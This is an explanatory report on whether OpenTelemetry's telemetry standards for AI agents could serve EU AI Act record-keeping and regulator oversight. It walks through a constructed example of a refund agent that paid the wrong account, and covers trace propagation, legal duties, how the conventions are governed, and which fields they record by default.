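# Can open observability standards become infrastructure for regulating deployed AI agents?

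## What an agent's telemetry contains and why regulators want it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, databases and payment services. As it runs, the software around the model automatically emits data on what the system called, when, how long each call took and whether it failed. Engineers use this data, called telemetry, to work out what a system is doing, a practice known as observability. Many of them rely on shared, openly published formats. The most widely used vendor-neutral formats come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that is now extending them to agents. Lawmakers have begun to require records of what some AI systems do. If the telemetry engineers collect to fix faults could also serve regulators, much of what is needed to supervise agents would already exist. Whether it can is in dispute, and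 a good part of the dispute depends on what the telemetry contains.

### Logs, spans and traces

The simplest kind of telemetry is the log, a timestamped message from some part of a program. The sample line in OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* records the second in February 2021 when a server started to answer a request for its home page. A retailer's equivalent might read "14:02:11 refund issued, 180.00 EUR". That is useful but omits what led to the refund. OpenTelemetry criticizes logs for usually lacking this kind of context, such as where in the program a call came from. Metrics, which are numbers added up over a period (an error rate, requests per minute), give even less detail about any single customer's case.

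A span supplies the missing context by recording one timed operation. It has a name, a start, an end and attributes, which are named fields such as the type of request or the code that the server returned. Each span also carries its own identifier and that of the trace it belongs to. A trace links all the spans from one task under the same trace identifier. Every span except the topmost one, the root, also holds the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* compares the result to a collection of structured logs with context and hierarchy built in, and notes that the spans can come from different services and data centres.

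Developers choose what goes into the attributes. For example, OpenTelemetry suggests that a span tracking a shopper adding an item to a cart can record the IDs of the user, the item and the cart, but the shop doesn't have to record any of them. The project publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for common attributes, so that different products record the same thing in the same way. The conventions for agents are recent.

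### A refund to the wrong account

In a constructed example, a customer writes to a retailer that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the €180 back. The retailer runs a customer-service agent that calls a language model hosted by a model company and pays refunds through a payment company's tool. The machine was a present, so the order record lists both the buyer's account, ending 2214, and the recipient's, ending 7730. The customer writing is the buyer, who paid for the machine. The agent requests a refund to 7730, the payment company pays it, and the retailer's software sends the buyer a standard confirmation.

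The trace might look like this, with the firm that wrote each span and the seconds since the message arrived:

```
TRACE 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c

1  handle customer message             retailer          0.0–6.4
   ├─ 2  call model (read message)     retailer          0.1–1.9
   ├─ 3  look up order                 retailer          2.0–2.3
   ├─ 4  call model (choose action)    retailer          2.4–4.6
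   └─ 5  call payment tool             retailer          4.7–6.2
         └─ 6  pay refund              payment company   4.9–6.0
```

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) similarly describes an agentic system as a sequence of model calls, retrievals and tool invocations that produce a decision. Five of the six spans here come from the retailer's own software, including spans 2 and 4. Those two record the model calls from the retailer's side: when it sent each request, when the answer came back, and which model it asked for. The model company may well keep its own spans for the same calls, but they are not in this tree.

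An investigator who opened the trace could see that the second model call, span 4, came after the lookup and before the payment, which makes it the natural place to look for the mistake. What else the investigator can learn depends largely on what the retailer chose to record. If span 5 has an attribute for the destination account, the investigator can read "7730" there. If the retailer also uses content capture, which records the text of prompts, outputs and tool arguments as well as facts about them, the investigator can check whether the model received both accounts and whether anything marked one of them as the buyer's. Without content capture, spans 2 and 4 show little more than that the retailer called a model twice.

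Nothing in the trace would flag the refund as a mistake either. OpenTelemetry gives each span one of three statuses. "Error" means the operation failed, as when a server returns an internal error. "Ok" means a developer explicitly marked the span as successful. "Unset", the default, means the operation finished without an error. All six spans in the example would normally be "Unset", because no operation failed. A refund to the buyer would have produced the same tree with the same statuses, and the only difference would be four digits in one attribute, if that attribute was recorded at all.

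The format does not check the values a program writes, either. OpenTelemetry's own teaching example includes a child span that ends four hours after its parent, presumably because of a typo, but the span is still well formed.

### How spans from different firms join up

Span 6 comes from another company's computers, and it belongs to the tree only because the retailer's software passed along an identifier. Engineers call this context propagation. The common format for it is W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that standardises web technology. When the agent calls the payment tool over the web, the retailer's tracing software adds one extra line to the request, a header called `traceparent`:

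`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The opening `00` is the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, and the 16 after that identify the calling operation, here span 5. The final `01` means that the caller may have recorded its side of the call. The payment company's software reads the header and records span 6 under the same trace identifier, with span 5 as its parent. If the payment company then calls a bank, it passes on the trace identifier and replaces span 5's identifier with span 6's.

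The header's only purpose is to let someone correlate records later. It doesn't transfer the records themselves, and W3C forbids putting personal information in it. In the example, the retailer stores span 5 and the payment company stores span 6, so anyone who wants the full tree has to obtain both and match them. A shared identifier makes the matching trivial, but it doesn't give anyone a right to see the other firm's records.

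If the header never arrives, W3C's processing model has the receiving system create a new trace identifier and carry on. The retailer then has a trace that stops at span 5, with a request sent and a success code returned. The payment company has a separate trace, under an unrelated identifier, that starts with the refund. Both traces are accurate, but neither links to the other. An investigator could try to match them by amount and time, which is easy for one unusual refund but much harder at a company that pays out thousands an hour. The retailer's five-span tree also looks complete, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a sixth span exists under another identifier or was never recorded.

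The monitoring vendor Dynatrace describes traces that break because two tracing tools use different headers, or because routers and messaging systems between them fail to forward the header. Services can also break traces deliberately. W3C permits a service to restart a trace, for instance on authentication requests to or from external services, because a shared identifier lets a downstream company work out that several requests belong to one transaction. W3C considers this privacy risk "theoretical rather than practical" and asks vendors to keep restarts few. Services may also restart traces for security, since a hostile caller could forge colliding identifiers, or mark every request for recording and increase the receiver's tracing bill. A payment company that ignores outside identifiers is therefore not necessarily hiding anything.

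The receiver may not record a span even when the header arrives intact. W3C treats the recording flag as a recommendation, partly because the receiver may be under heavier load than the caller. Many systems also save money by sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of traces, such as one in a hundred. Even if the work is recorded, it might appear as a separate trace that begins hours after the agent's trace has ended, for example if the payment company queued refunds and paid them overnight. OpenTelemetry provides span links for joining such traces, but they are optional.

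### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act's logging requirement applies to systems it calls high-risk, which must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Recital 71, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties record-keeping to assessing whether a system complies with the Act. Authorities want this data because they cannot inspect an agent's conduct after the fact without a record of it.

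In the Act, "log" has a broader meaning than in engineering and covers any automatic record of events, so a span would seem to qualify. But Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record, among other things, the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 also does not mention a format, a shared identifier, sampling or protection against later changes. European harmonised standards are supposed to supply some of that detail.

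Keeping the logs is a separate duty that falls on both providers and deployers. A provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control.

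That last condition matters a great deal for agents. Suppose the refund agent were high-risk. If the retailer built it on a bought-in model and put it into service under its own name, the retailer would be both provider and deployer and would have to keep spans 1 to 5. Span 6 is outside its control, and the payment company only supplies a tool, so it is neither provider nor deployer of the agent. The Act covers such suppliers in Article 25(4). As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Whether the retailer could ever see span 6 would then depend on how well the parties drafted that agreement.

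### Which agents, and from when

Most agents are not high-risk systems under the Act. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and toys, or its intended purpose can be on the list in Annex III, which includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026, and the law firm Arthur Cox reads them to mean that a system whose intended purpose matches no use case in Annex III cannot be high-risk by that route, however autonomous it is. Writing code, booking travel and answering customers are not on the list. The refund agent is therefore not high-risk, though it probably would be if the retailer also used it to decide which customers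 may buy on credit.

The Act does not define "AI agent", but agents can still count as AI systems under it, according to the European Commission's published answers, reported in ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). The Commission calls its own thinking on agents preliminary. Today, the retailer's agent is subject to the Act's transparency duties. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these duties apply to products that talk to users, whether or not the products are high-risk. They do not require the retailer to keep a trace.

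The EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems are law but do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force less than a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union said the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but they do affect which systems must comply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where Annex I products may be exempt from some of the Act's requirements, potentially including Articles 12 and 19, because sector law already protects people equally well. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that launches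 a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore run it without Article 12 logging for years, unless it significantly changes the design. How often systems lose this exemption will depend on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

Mahale points out that the right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions, in Article 86, has applied since August 2026, while the logs that could support an explanation are not required until December 2027. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because most of Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is also deferred. Still, until the logs are required, any records behind such an explanation will be ones that firms keep for their own reasons, which for many agents means ordinary telemetry.

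### What people want to do with the records

This report considers three uses of an agent's telemetry. In incident reporting, a firm uses its records to reconstruct what went wrong and informs the authority. In liability, a court or an insurer uses the records to decide whether the retailer, the model company or the payment company bears the loss. In regulator access, an authority reads the records itself instead of relying on the firm's account.

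There are also three views about which records regulators should rely on. The first is to extend the telemetry standards that firms already use with whatever fields regulators need. The second is to write a separate standard for audit records, which are kept so that an outsider can later check what happened. This standard would set rules on their content, retention and protection. The third is to rely on independent records instead of those the regulated firm keeps. Span 6 is an example, because it comes from a system that neither the agent nor the retailer's own logging controls.

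## How open telemetry standards are made and adopted

A regulator that wants to build on existing telemetry standards needs to know how often they change and who can change them. Both depend on where the standards came from. Engineers wrote them, with little involvement from regulators, so that they could change monitoring tools without rewriting their own software.

### From Dapper to OpenTelemetry

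In 2010, Google engineers published a paper on Dapper, a system they had built to find which machines were slowing down a request, since one web search could pass through thousands of them. Dapper gave each request an identifier, recorded the work as a tree of spans and sampled requests to limit overhead. The recording code sat in a few libraries that almost all of Google's programs shared, so most developers got tracing without writing any code for it. OpenTelemetry's concepts of traces and spans come largely from that paper, whose lead author, Ben Sigelman, later co-created OpenTelemetry.

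Other companies copied the design but had no equivalent of Google's shared libraries. Monitoring vendors each wrote their own libraries, which locked customers in. According to OpenTelemetry's own history, a customer who wanted to change vendors had to remove the old vendor's libraries from its code and add the new vendor's.

Two open projects tried to fix this. OpenTracing gave developers a common interface to write against, whichever monitoring tool they used. OpenCensus, which came out of Google, supplied libraries that collected the data. But a developer writing a database driver, say, had to choose between them or support both, so the original problem remained on a smaller scale. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that hosts shared infrastructure software, helped the two projects merge into OpenTelemetry in May 2019. The merger was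 meant to end the split, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). OpenTracing closed in January 2022 and OpenCensus in July 2023.

Even with a shared library, two companies' systems must pass trace identifiers in the same header to link their traces. W3C's Trace Context, which defines the `traceparent` header in the refund example, became a finished W3C standard in February 2020 and gave competing tools a common header.

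CNCF accepted OpenTelemetry in 2019, moved it to the incubation stage in 2021 and graduated it in May 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026). Graduation is CNCF's highest maturity level and requires production use at many organisations, documented governance, an independent security audit and stable programming interfaces. But CNCF assesses the project as a whole, and the conventions for AI agents were not stable when OpenTelemetry graduated. OpenTelemetry called them "emerging" in its post about graduating.

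### How a field gets into the conventions

Suppose a developer at the retailer wants a standard attribute for the account that receives a refund. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the code-hosting site the project uses, can propose one. The developer opens an issue describing the need and then a pull request, a proposed edit to the files that define the conventions. A special interest group of contributors who work on that area discusses the proposal online and in open meetings. Approvers, experienced contributors with review rights over the area, ask for changes or sign off. A maintainer then merges the edit, and it appears in the next release.

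Changes that affect the whole project go through a longer written proposal. One such proposal, merged in June 2026 after long discussion, lets a developer attach an attribute once and have it appear on all telemetry from the same piece of work. Above the interest groups, a Technical Committee looks after the specification and a Governance Committee runs the organisation. Active contributors elect the Governance Committee, and 345 of 836 eligible contributors voted in October 2026, according to OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2026 Governance Committee Election Results* (2026).

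Each convention carries a stability level:

- **Development** means that names and structure can change in any release. Users who upgrade may have to rewrite searches, dashboards and alerts, and old and new records may not match.
- **Release Candidate** means that the group thinks the convention is finished and wants final objections. Changes are still possible, but users should expect few.
- **Stable** means that the project will not break the convention within the same major version, so users can upgrade without rewriting anything.

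For example, conventions for Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs across many servers, have moved up these levels. Version 1.41 of the conventions moved container attributes to Release Candidate, and version 1.42 marked core Kubernetes attributes as stable.

A field can also disappear from the data without being renamed, because the conventions specify whether tools should record each attribute by default. In v1.42 the project downgraded one network address from "recommended" to "opt-in" on two web-traffic metrics. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly digest from a large monitoring vendor, warned that the address might disappear from dashboards that rely on it. The change was meant to reduce the number of separate data series a system has to store, which is a sensible engineering goal, but it could leave investigators without an address they need.

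According to observability news (2025), OpenTelemetry's Governance Committee set out in November 2025 how it would respond to users' complaints about the project's complexity and lack of stability. Stability also affects adoption, because some large companies ban beta software. Dash0, a monitoring vendor, notes that these companies can start using a project once it reaches version 1.0 and graduates.

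### The agent conventions since 2024

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers of tracing tools for language models invented their own attribute names rather than wait for a standard. OpenTelemetry formed its generative AI interest group in April 2024 with the modest aim of standardising records of model calls, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* encouraged developers to try the conventions only in "limited non-critical workloads". As of mid-2024, the conventions did not yet cover tools or agents, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* by Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog.

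Most of what the conventions now offer for agents arrived from v1.37 onwards, in mid-2025 and after:

| Version | Main changes | What it would mean for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v1.37 | New way of recording chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` | A search on the old provider field misses new spans |
| v1.38 | Standard event for evaluation results; more detail on tool calls | If another program grades the agent's answers, its scores have a standard place |
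| v1.39 | Conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | The payment company's span can join the trace when the agent reaches the payment tool through MCP |
| v1.40 | Retrieval spans; counts of cached text | A search of the retailer's refund policy gets its own kind of span |
| v1.41 | Separate kinds of span for remote and local agents; tool name required in the span's name | The trace distinguishes an agent in the retailer's own software from one on a supplier's service |
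| v1.42 | Move to a separate repository | No change to the records themselves |

The rewrite in v1.37 caused the most disruption. Earlier versions recorded each message as a separate event, so a long conversation produced many small records that were hard to search and piece together. The new version groups them into three attributes, one each for the system's instructions, the input messages and the output messages. With content capture on, an investigator could read in one place everything the model received before it chose account 7730.

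To avoid breaking existing users' dashboards, OpenTelemetry told tools that already used v1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep emitting the old format by default and offer the new one through a switch. A tool can therefore support the latest conventions and still produce records in the old format unless someone turns the switch on. Groves found this in OpenTelemetry's own Python package, which by default still emitted a format derived from v1.28. Two firms could install the same package, truthfully say they follow the conventions, and give an investigator records with different fields.

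MCP is an open protocol through which agents connect to tools. Before v1.39, traces often broke at that connection. The new conventions specify how both sides pass on the trace identifier. To avoid double counting, they also specify that if another tracing library has already recorded the tool call, the MCP library adds its details to that span instead of creating a second one.

Version 1.41 split agent spans into two kinds, which is useful to an investigator. Software that calls an agent on another company's service now records a "client" span, and software that runs the agent itself records an "internal" one. The same release made a breaking change by requiring every tool-call span's name to include the tool's name.

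In June 2026 the project moved these definitions to a separate repository so that the interest group could release changes without waiting for the main conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* replaces the old pages and links to the new repository. That repository had no stable release by early December 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that it had no official release at all in August, and Holloran (2026) notes in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in it still carried the Development label on 4 December.

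Some websites, such as Business Tech Navigator, wrongly report that the group has already released a stable specification. OpenTelemetry has said it will update its advice on switching versions before it marks the conventions stable, so a stable release should come with some warning. In May, Greptime found no public timetable for one.

### Why firms adopt a moving standard

Firms adopt OpenTelemetry mainly because it makes monitoring vendors easier to replace. A developer adds recording code once, and the company can later send the data to a different vendor by changing a setting. A company that already uses OpenTelemetry also saves work when it adds agents, because it can apply its existing sampling and redaction rules to their data.

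Buyers then put pressure on vendors. Greptime reports that in a survey by Elastic, 89% of respondents who used OpenTelemetry in production rated vendors' compliance with it as critical or very important. Elastic itself sells monitoring software, so its survey is weak evidence of how the whole market behaves, but vendors have acted as if buyers care. CNCF's graduation announcement includes praise from competing vendors such as Datadog, Splunk, Grafana Labs and Honeycomb. In it, Michele Mancioppi of Dash0, who is also an OpenTelemetry maintainer, says that vendors used to compete on who had the best telemetry and now "compete on who does the best with the telemetry everybody has". Smaller vendors probably gain most from this, since they no longer have to write recording code for every database and web framework to win a customer.

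None of these reasons involves outside inspection. Still, firms in regulated fields use OpenTelemetry, sometimes to track more than server faults. The chief architect of FICO's software business says in the same announcement that FICO uses it for business events, including performance data from running its customers' decision strategies. FICO is best known for credit scores, and the EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. The quotation is promotional, and the architect doesn't say which decisions the data covers, but it suggests that OpenTelemetry can carry records of automated decisions in a business close to what the Act covers.

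### How widely firms use it

CNCF reports more than 1.36 billion downloads of OpenTelemetry's JavaScript interface in the year before the project graduated, and more than 1.3 billion of the Python one. These figures are hard to interpret because automated build systems download packages repeatedly, and other software often pulls them in without the developer choosing them. They show that OpenTelemetry is built into a lot of software, but not how many firms collect or read the data.

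Estimates of the share of firms using OpenTelemetry vary a lot. The project's post on graduation quotes one of its maintainers referring to "the 25% of skeptics" who don't use it, but doesn't give a source for the figure. A summary of Elastic's *Observability trends for 2026 (Part 2)*, which draws on a survey of over 500 IT decision-makers, describes adoption as modest but accelerating. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry froze its public list of adopters and its lists of vendors and integrations while deciding whether to retire them, and gave limited maintainer time as a reason for the review (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

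For agents, the best evidence of adoption is which products can emit OpenTelemetry data. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform in October 2026, as a public beta covering its main model interface and its hosted agents. If the refund agent ran on Claude, the retailer could send those traces to the monitoring tools it already used. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, which write code, can also emit OpenTelemetry data. So can Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, and Microsoft's and Pydantic's frameworks for building agents. But the volume of data is a problem. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) calls a coding agent's output a "wall of text" that is expensive to store, and advises developers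 on reducing it.

Customers may not have switched on an available export option, and no public figure shows how many have. Products that emit OpenTelemetry data also may not use OpenTelemetry's names in their records. Wang distinguishes between transport, which moves telemetry from one system to another, and meaning, which depends on the names and definitions of the fields. Transport for OpenTelemetry data works well today, but agreement on meaning is much less complete.

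### Rival vocabularies

The main rivals to OpenTelemetry's agent conventions are OpenInference, from the AI monitoring company Arize, and OpenLLMetry, from the startup Traceloop. Both send data through OpenTelemetry's transport but originally used their own attribute names. If a dashboard queries `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` but the count arrives under another name, the dashboard may show zero without reporting an error.

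Groves compared what the rivals and about a dozen other tools emitted as of May 2026. OpenLLMetry had renamed its fields to match OpenTelemetry's earlier in the year and finished the work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Gemini models. It had adopted the names of the new message fields but not their structure, and it still emitted the old fields for existing users. OpenInference used its own names by default, and its adapter removed the standard names from the output of frameworks that already followed the standard. Groves ranked Microsoft's framework, Pydantic's and Amazon's Strands near the top. The ranking is one engineer's judgment. Groves had worked closely with the Strands team, and Datadog sells support for the official conventions.

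Some of the tools had subtler problems. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including numbers. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes of the span above them, so in the refund example the operation in span 5 would not have its own span, and its details would be recorded on the span above.

Companies can report different measurements under the same field name. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, the count of input tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies bill for, should include text reused from a cache. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count includes cached tokens but Anthropic's leaves them out. A tool that copies each company's figure into the standard field therefore makes a heavily cached Anthropic call look almost free beside an identical OpenAI one. Cost is a minor matter for most regulators, but any field that several companies fill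 in could have the same problem.

OpenInference and OpenLLMetry are converging on OpenTelemetry's names. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives and forwards telemetry, gained a component that translates both into the official fields. Arize has built a converter that lets OpenInference write official fields alongside its own, and has offered to donate its recording code to OpenTelemetry. The offer excludes OpenInference's vocabulary, which Datadog takes to mean that OpenTelemetry's conventions remain the canonical ones. Companies that write their own recording code may be the hardest cases. Groves has seen such code range from perfect to "wildly off", with fields named after internal jargon.

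### Who decides

OpenTelemetry is an open project run mostly by people from companies that sell or heavily use monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2025 Governance Committee Election Results* (2025) names five winners of two-year terms. CNCF's announcement gives employers for three of them, Honeycomb, Grafana Labs and OllyGarden, all observability companies. A Technical Committee member who wrote about the project's staffing in October 2026 had worked on OpenTelemetry at New Relic and then Grafana Labs, both monitoring vendors. For the generative AI group, AI Era's *OpenTelemetry gen_ai.* Semantic Conventions* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Elastic and several startups. That page gets some of the conventions' span names wrong, so its list may not be exact, but it fits the pattern.

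No regulator, court or consumer group is among them. Such bodies are free to take part, but the work happens in technical discussions on GitHub, and people earn votes and review rights by contributing. A customer who lost money through an agent has little reason to know the group exists. Large users do have a voice, mostly on reliability and cost.

The choice of fields reflects this. Greptime's list of changes from v1.37 to v1.41 includes fields for cached tokens, reasoning tokens and streaming delays, but none for who authorised an action or whom it affected. Standard fields could record five different token counts for the model call in span 4, but there is no standard field for the account that received the €180. That account would appear only in the tool call's arguments, which the conventions leave out by default.

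New fields often begin as something a company has already built. For example, OpenTelemetry v1.38 adopted extensions that Pydantic had written for recording evaluation results. A regulator with a good proposal but no working code would be at a disadvantage, and would also have to compete for reviewers' time. The Technical Committee member who wrote in October argues that the project's main constraint is a shortage of maintainers, not a lack of ideas or adoption. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding support to each agent framework also takes "substantial engineering time", and describes an attempt to hand much of that work to AI agents.

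Outside organisations may be able to avoid the queue. In May 2026 OpenTelemetry accepted a proposal that lets them publish their own conventions on top of the central ones, in a form its tools can check. A regulator could use this to define a field for the recipient of a payment without first persuading the interest group, though it would still have to get firms to fill in the field.

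## The case for regulating through existing telemetry standards

The retailer in the refund example would probably trace its agent even if no law required it, because its engineers need to find faults and control costs. If a regulator accepted those traces as evidence, the retailer might have to keep some of them longer and record a few more fields, but it would already be paying for the libraries, the storage and the people who maintain them.

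A shared vocabulary would also make supervision practical. An authority that oversees several hundred firms can't learn several hundred log formats. If every firm records a tool's name in `gen_ai.tool.name`, an investigator can run the same search on any firm's traces, and the authority can write one program to check them all. Firms that answer to several authorities would save work too. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches each automated check to every relevant rulebook. In the paper's test, one run of checks produced evidence for parts of five rulebooks, including the EU AI Act and HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

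The best argument for this view is probably that firms are less likely to neglect telemetry than logs kept only for inspectors. Engineers look at traces every day, so if a software update breaks them, somebody notices quickly. Nobody has much reason to look at an inspection log until an inspector asks for it, perhaps two years after it stopped recording the field that matters. Bandara and colleagues make a related complaint that evidence staff compile by hand for auditors can be out of date before the auditor reads it, and that hand-kept lists of a firm's AI systems leave out the ones developers set up without telling anyone. None of the research below tests whether firms maintain telemetry better than compliance logs, but the claim fits how most people treat records they never use.

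All of this assumes that the traces contain what a regulator needs, which depends on the individual fields.

### The agent conventions, field by field

OpenTelemetry's conventions give each kind of step an operation name, and four of these matter most for agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent`, which records someone setting up an agent, usually on a supplier's service, and `invoke_agent`, which records one run of it. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines `chat`, which records a call to a model, and `execute_tool`, which records the use of a tool.

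Every attribute has one of four requirement levels. A required attribute must appear on every span of its kind. A conditionally required one must appear if some condition is met, such as that the application supplied a value. Recording tools should normally include recommended attributes, and they add opt-in attributes only if the user asks for them.

The retailer runs the agent inside its own software, so the refund trace would have no `create_agent` span. Span 1 would be an `invoke_agent` span, spans 2 and 4 `chat` spans, and spans 3 (the order lookup) and 5 (the payment) `execute_tool` spans. The payment company's span 6 may not follow the agent conventions. The table fills in the main attributes with invented values, using the requirement levels of April 2026.

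| Attribute | Kind of span | Level | Value in the refund trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | All | Required | `invoke_agent`, `chat` or `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Agent, model | Required | `openai` |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | Agent | Conditionally required | `agent_31` |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | Agent | Conditionally required | `refund-assistant` |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | Agent | Conditionally required | `2.4.0` |
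| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Agent, model | Conditionally required | `conv_88120` |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Agent, model | Conditionally required | `support-large` |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Agent, model | Recommended | `support-large-0914` |
| `server.address` | Model, remote agent | Recommended | `models.example` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool | Recommended | `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Tool | Recommended | `call_Qd22` |
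| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Agent, model | Opt-in | The retailer's standing instructions to the agent |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Agent, model | Opt-in | The customer's complaint and the order record |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Agent, model | Opt-in | The model's request to call `issue_refund` |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Agent, model | Opt-in | The tools the agent could have used |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Tool | Opt-in | €180.00 to account 7730 |
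| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Tool | Opt-in | "Paid" |

The conventions strictly require very little. On a tool span, the operation name is the only attribute that must always appear, although since v1.41 the span's name must include the tool's name. Conditional requirements also leave a lot to the firm. The agent's version is mandatory "when available", so a retailer that never numbers its versions can omit it and still follow the conventions.

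The tool span also has no field for the agent that called the tool. An investigator has to follow the parent link from span 5 up to span 1 to find `refund-assistant`. That works if the trace is intact, but a payment span separated from the rest of its trace doesn't identify the agent.

The requested and responding models can differ for ordinary reasons. The requested model is the name specified in the retailer's code, which may be an alias that the model company redirects to newer models over time. Bandara and colleagues found one such alias, `gpt-4o-latest`, in the traces they examined. The responding model field is supposed to identify the exact model that responded, which an investigator would need to know to reproduce the mistake or find other customers it affected. But the field is only recommended, and a later version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework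 spans* drops it from the agent span, presumably because one agent run can involve several models. The list of fields may have changed again since OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository.

The provider name can be wrong. OpenTelemetry warns that it reflects the recording library's best knowledge and "may differ from the actual model provider". Many companies let customers reach their models through OpenAI's interface, so a library written for OpenAI can record `openai` when another company answered the call. That happened in the table, where the server address points to a different host. But OpenTelemetry requires only the provider name and merely recommends the address, so an investigator with only the required fields could write to the wrong company.

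### Content capture and its default

The opt-in rows of the table contain almost everything the agent read, wrote or asked for. OpenTelemetry describes three ways for developers to treat the instructions, inputs and outputs of a model:

- **Not recorded.** This is the default. Recording tools should leave the text out unless the user turns it on.
- **Recorded on the span.** OpenTelemetry thinks this suits systems with a manageable volume of data, where privacy rules don't apply or the telemetry store complies with them. Its example is a test environment.
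- **Stored elsewhere, with a reference on the span.** OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, because the firm can then set separate access rules for the text.

With the default setting, and with tool arguments and results also off, the retailer's part of the refund trace would look roughly like this:

```
1  invoke_agent refund-assistant      0.0–6.4   version 2.4.0, conv_88120
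   ├─ 2  chat support-large           0.1–1.9   812 tokens in, 64 out
   ├─ 3  execute_tool look_up_order   2.0–2.3   call_Qd21
   ├─ 4  chat support-large           2.4–4.6   1,140 tokens in, 41 out
   └─ 5  execute_tool issue_refund    4.7–6.2   call_Qd22
```

This is a decent record of what ran. It identifies the agent's version and the order of its steps, and it shows that the refund tool finished without an error. It doesn't show which account received the €180. Even if the customer's bank statement settled that, the trace couldn't explain why the agent chose account 7730. Any of the following mistakes could have produced these spans:

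- The order lookup returned only the recipient's account.
- The lookup returned both accounts without labels, and the model guessed.
- The lookup labelled both accounts correctly, and the model still chose the wrong one.
- The retailer's instructions told the agent to refund whoever received the goods.
- The model asked for a refund to 2214, and a bug in the retailer's software changed the account before the payment.

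Some of these are the retailer's fault, and the third might be a weakness in the model. The investigator could tell them apart if content capture were on. The result field on span 3 would show what the lookup returned, and the instructions and input messages on span 4 would show what the model received. The model's output message includes the arguments it generated for the tool call. If those contained 2214 and the arguments on span 5 contained 7730, the fault would be in the software between the model and the tool.

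OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default for good reasons. Long conversations are expensive to store and full of personal data. Bandara and colleagues checked 2,847 traces from a financial services workspace and found 43 email addresses, 19 phone numbers, 112 full names and 7 patterns that matched Australian tax file numbers, all unredacted. A rule that made every firm record full content on its spans would create many more stores of unredacted personal data, often open to any engineer with access to the monitoring tool.

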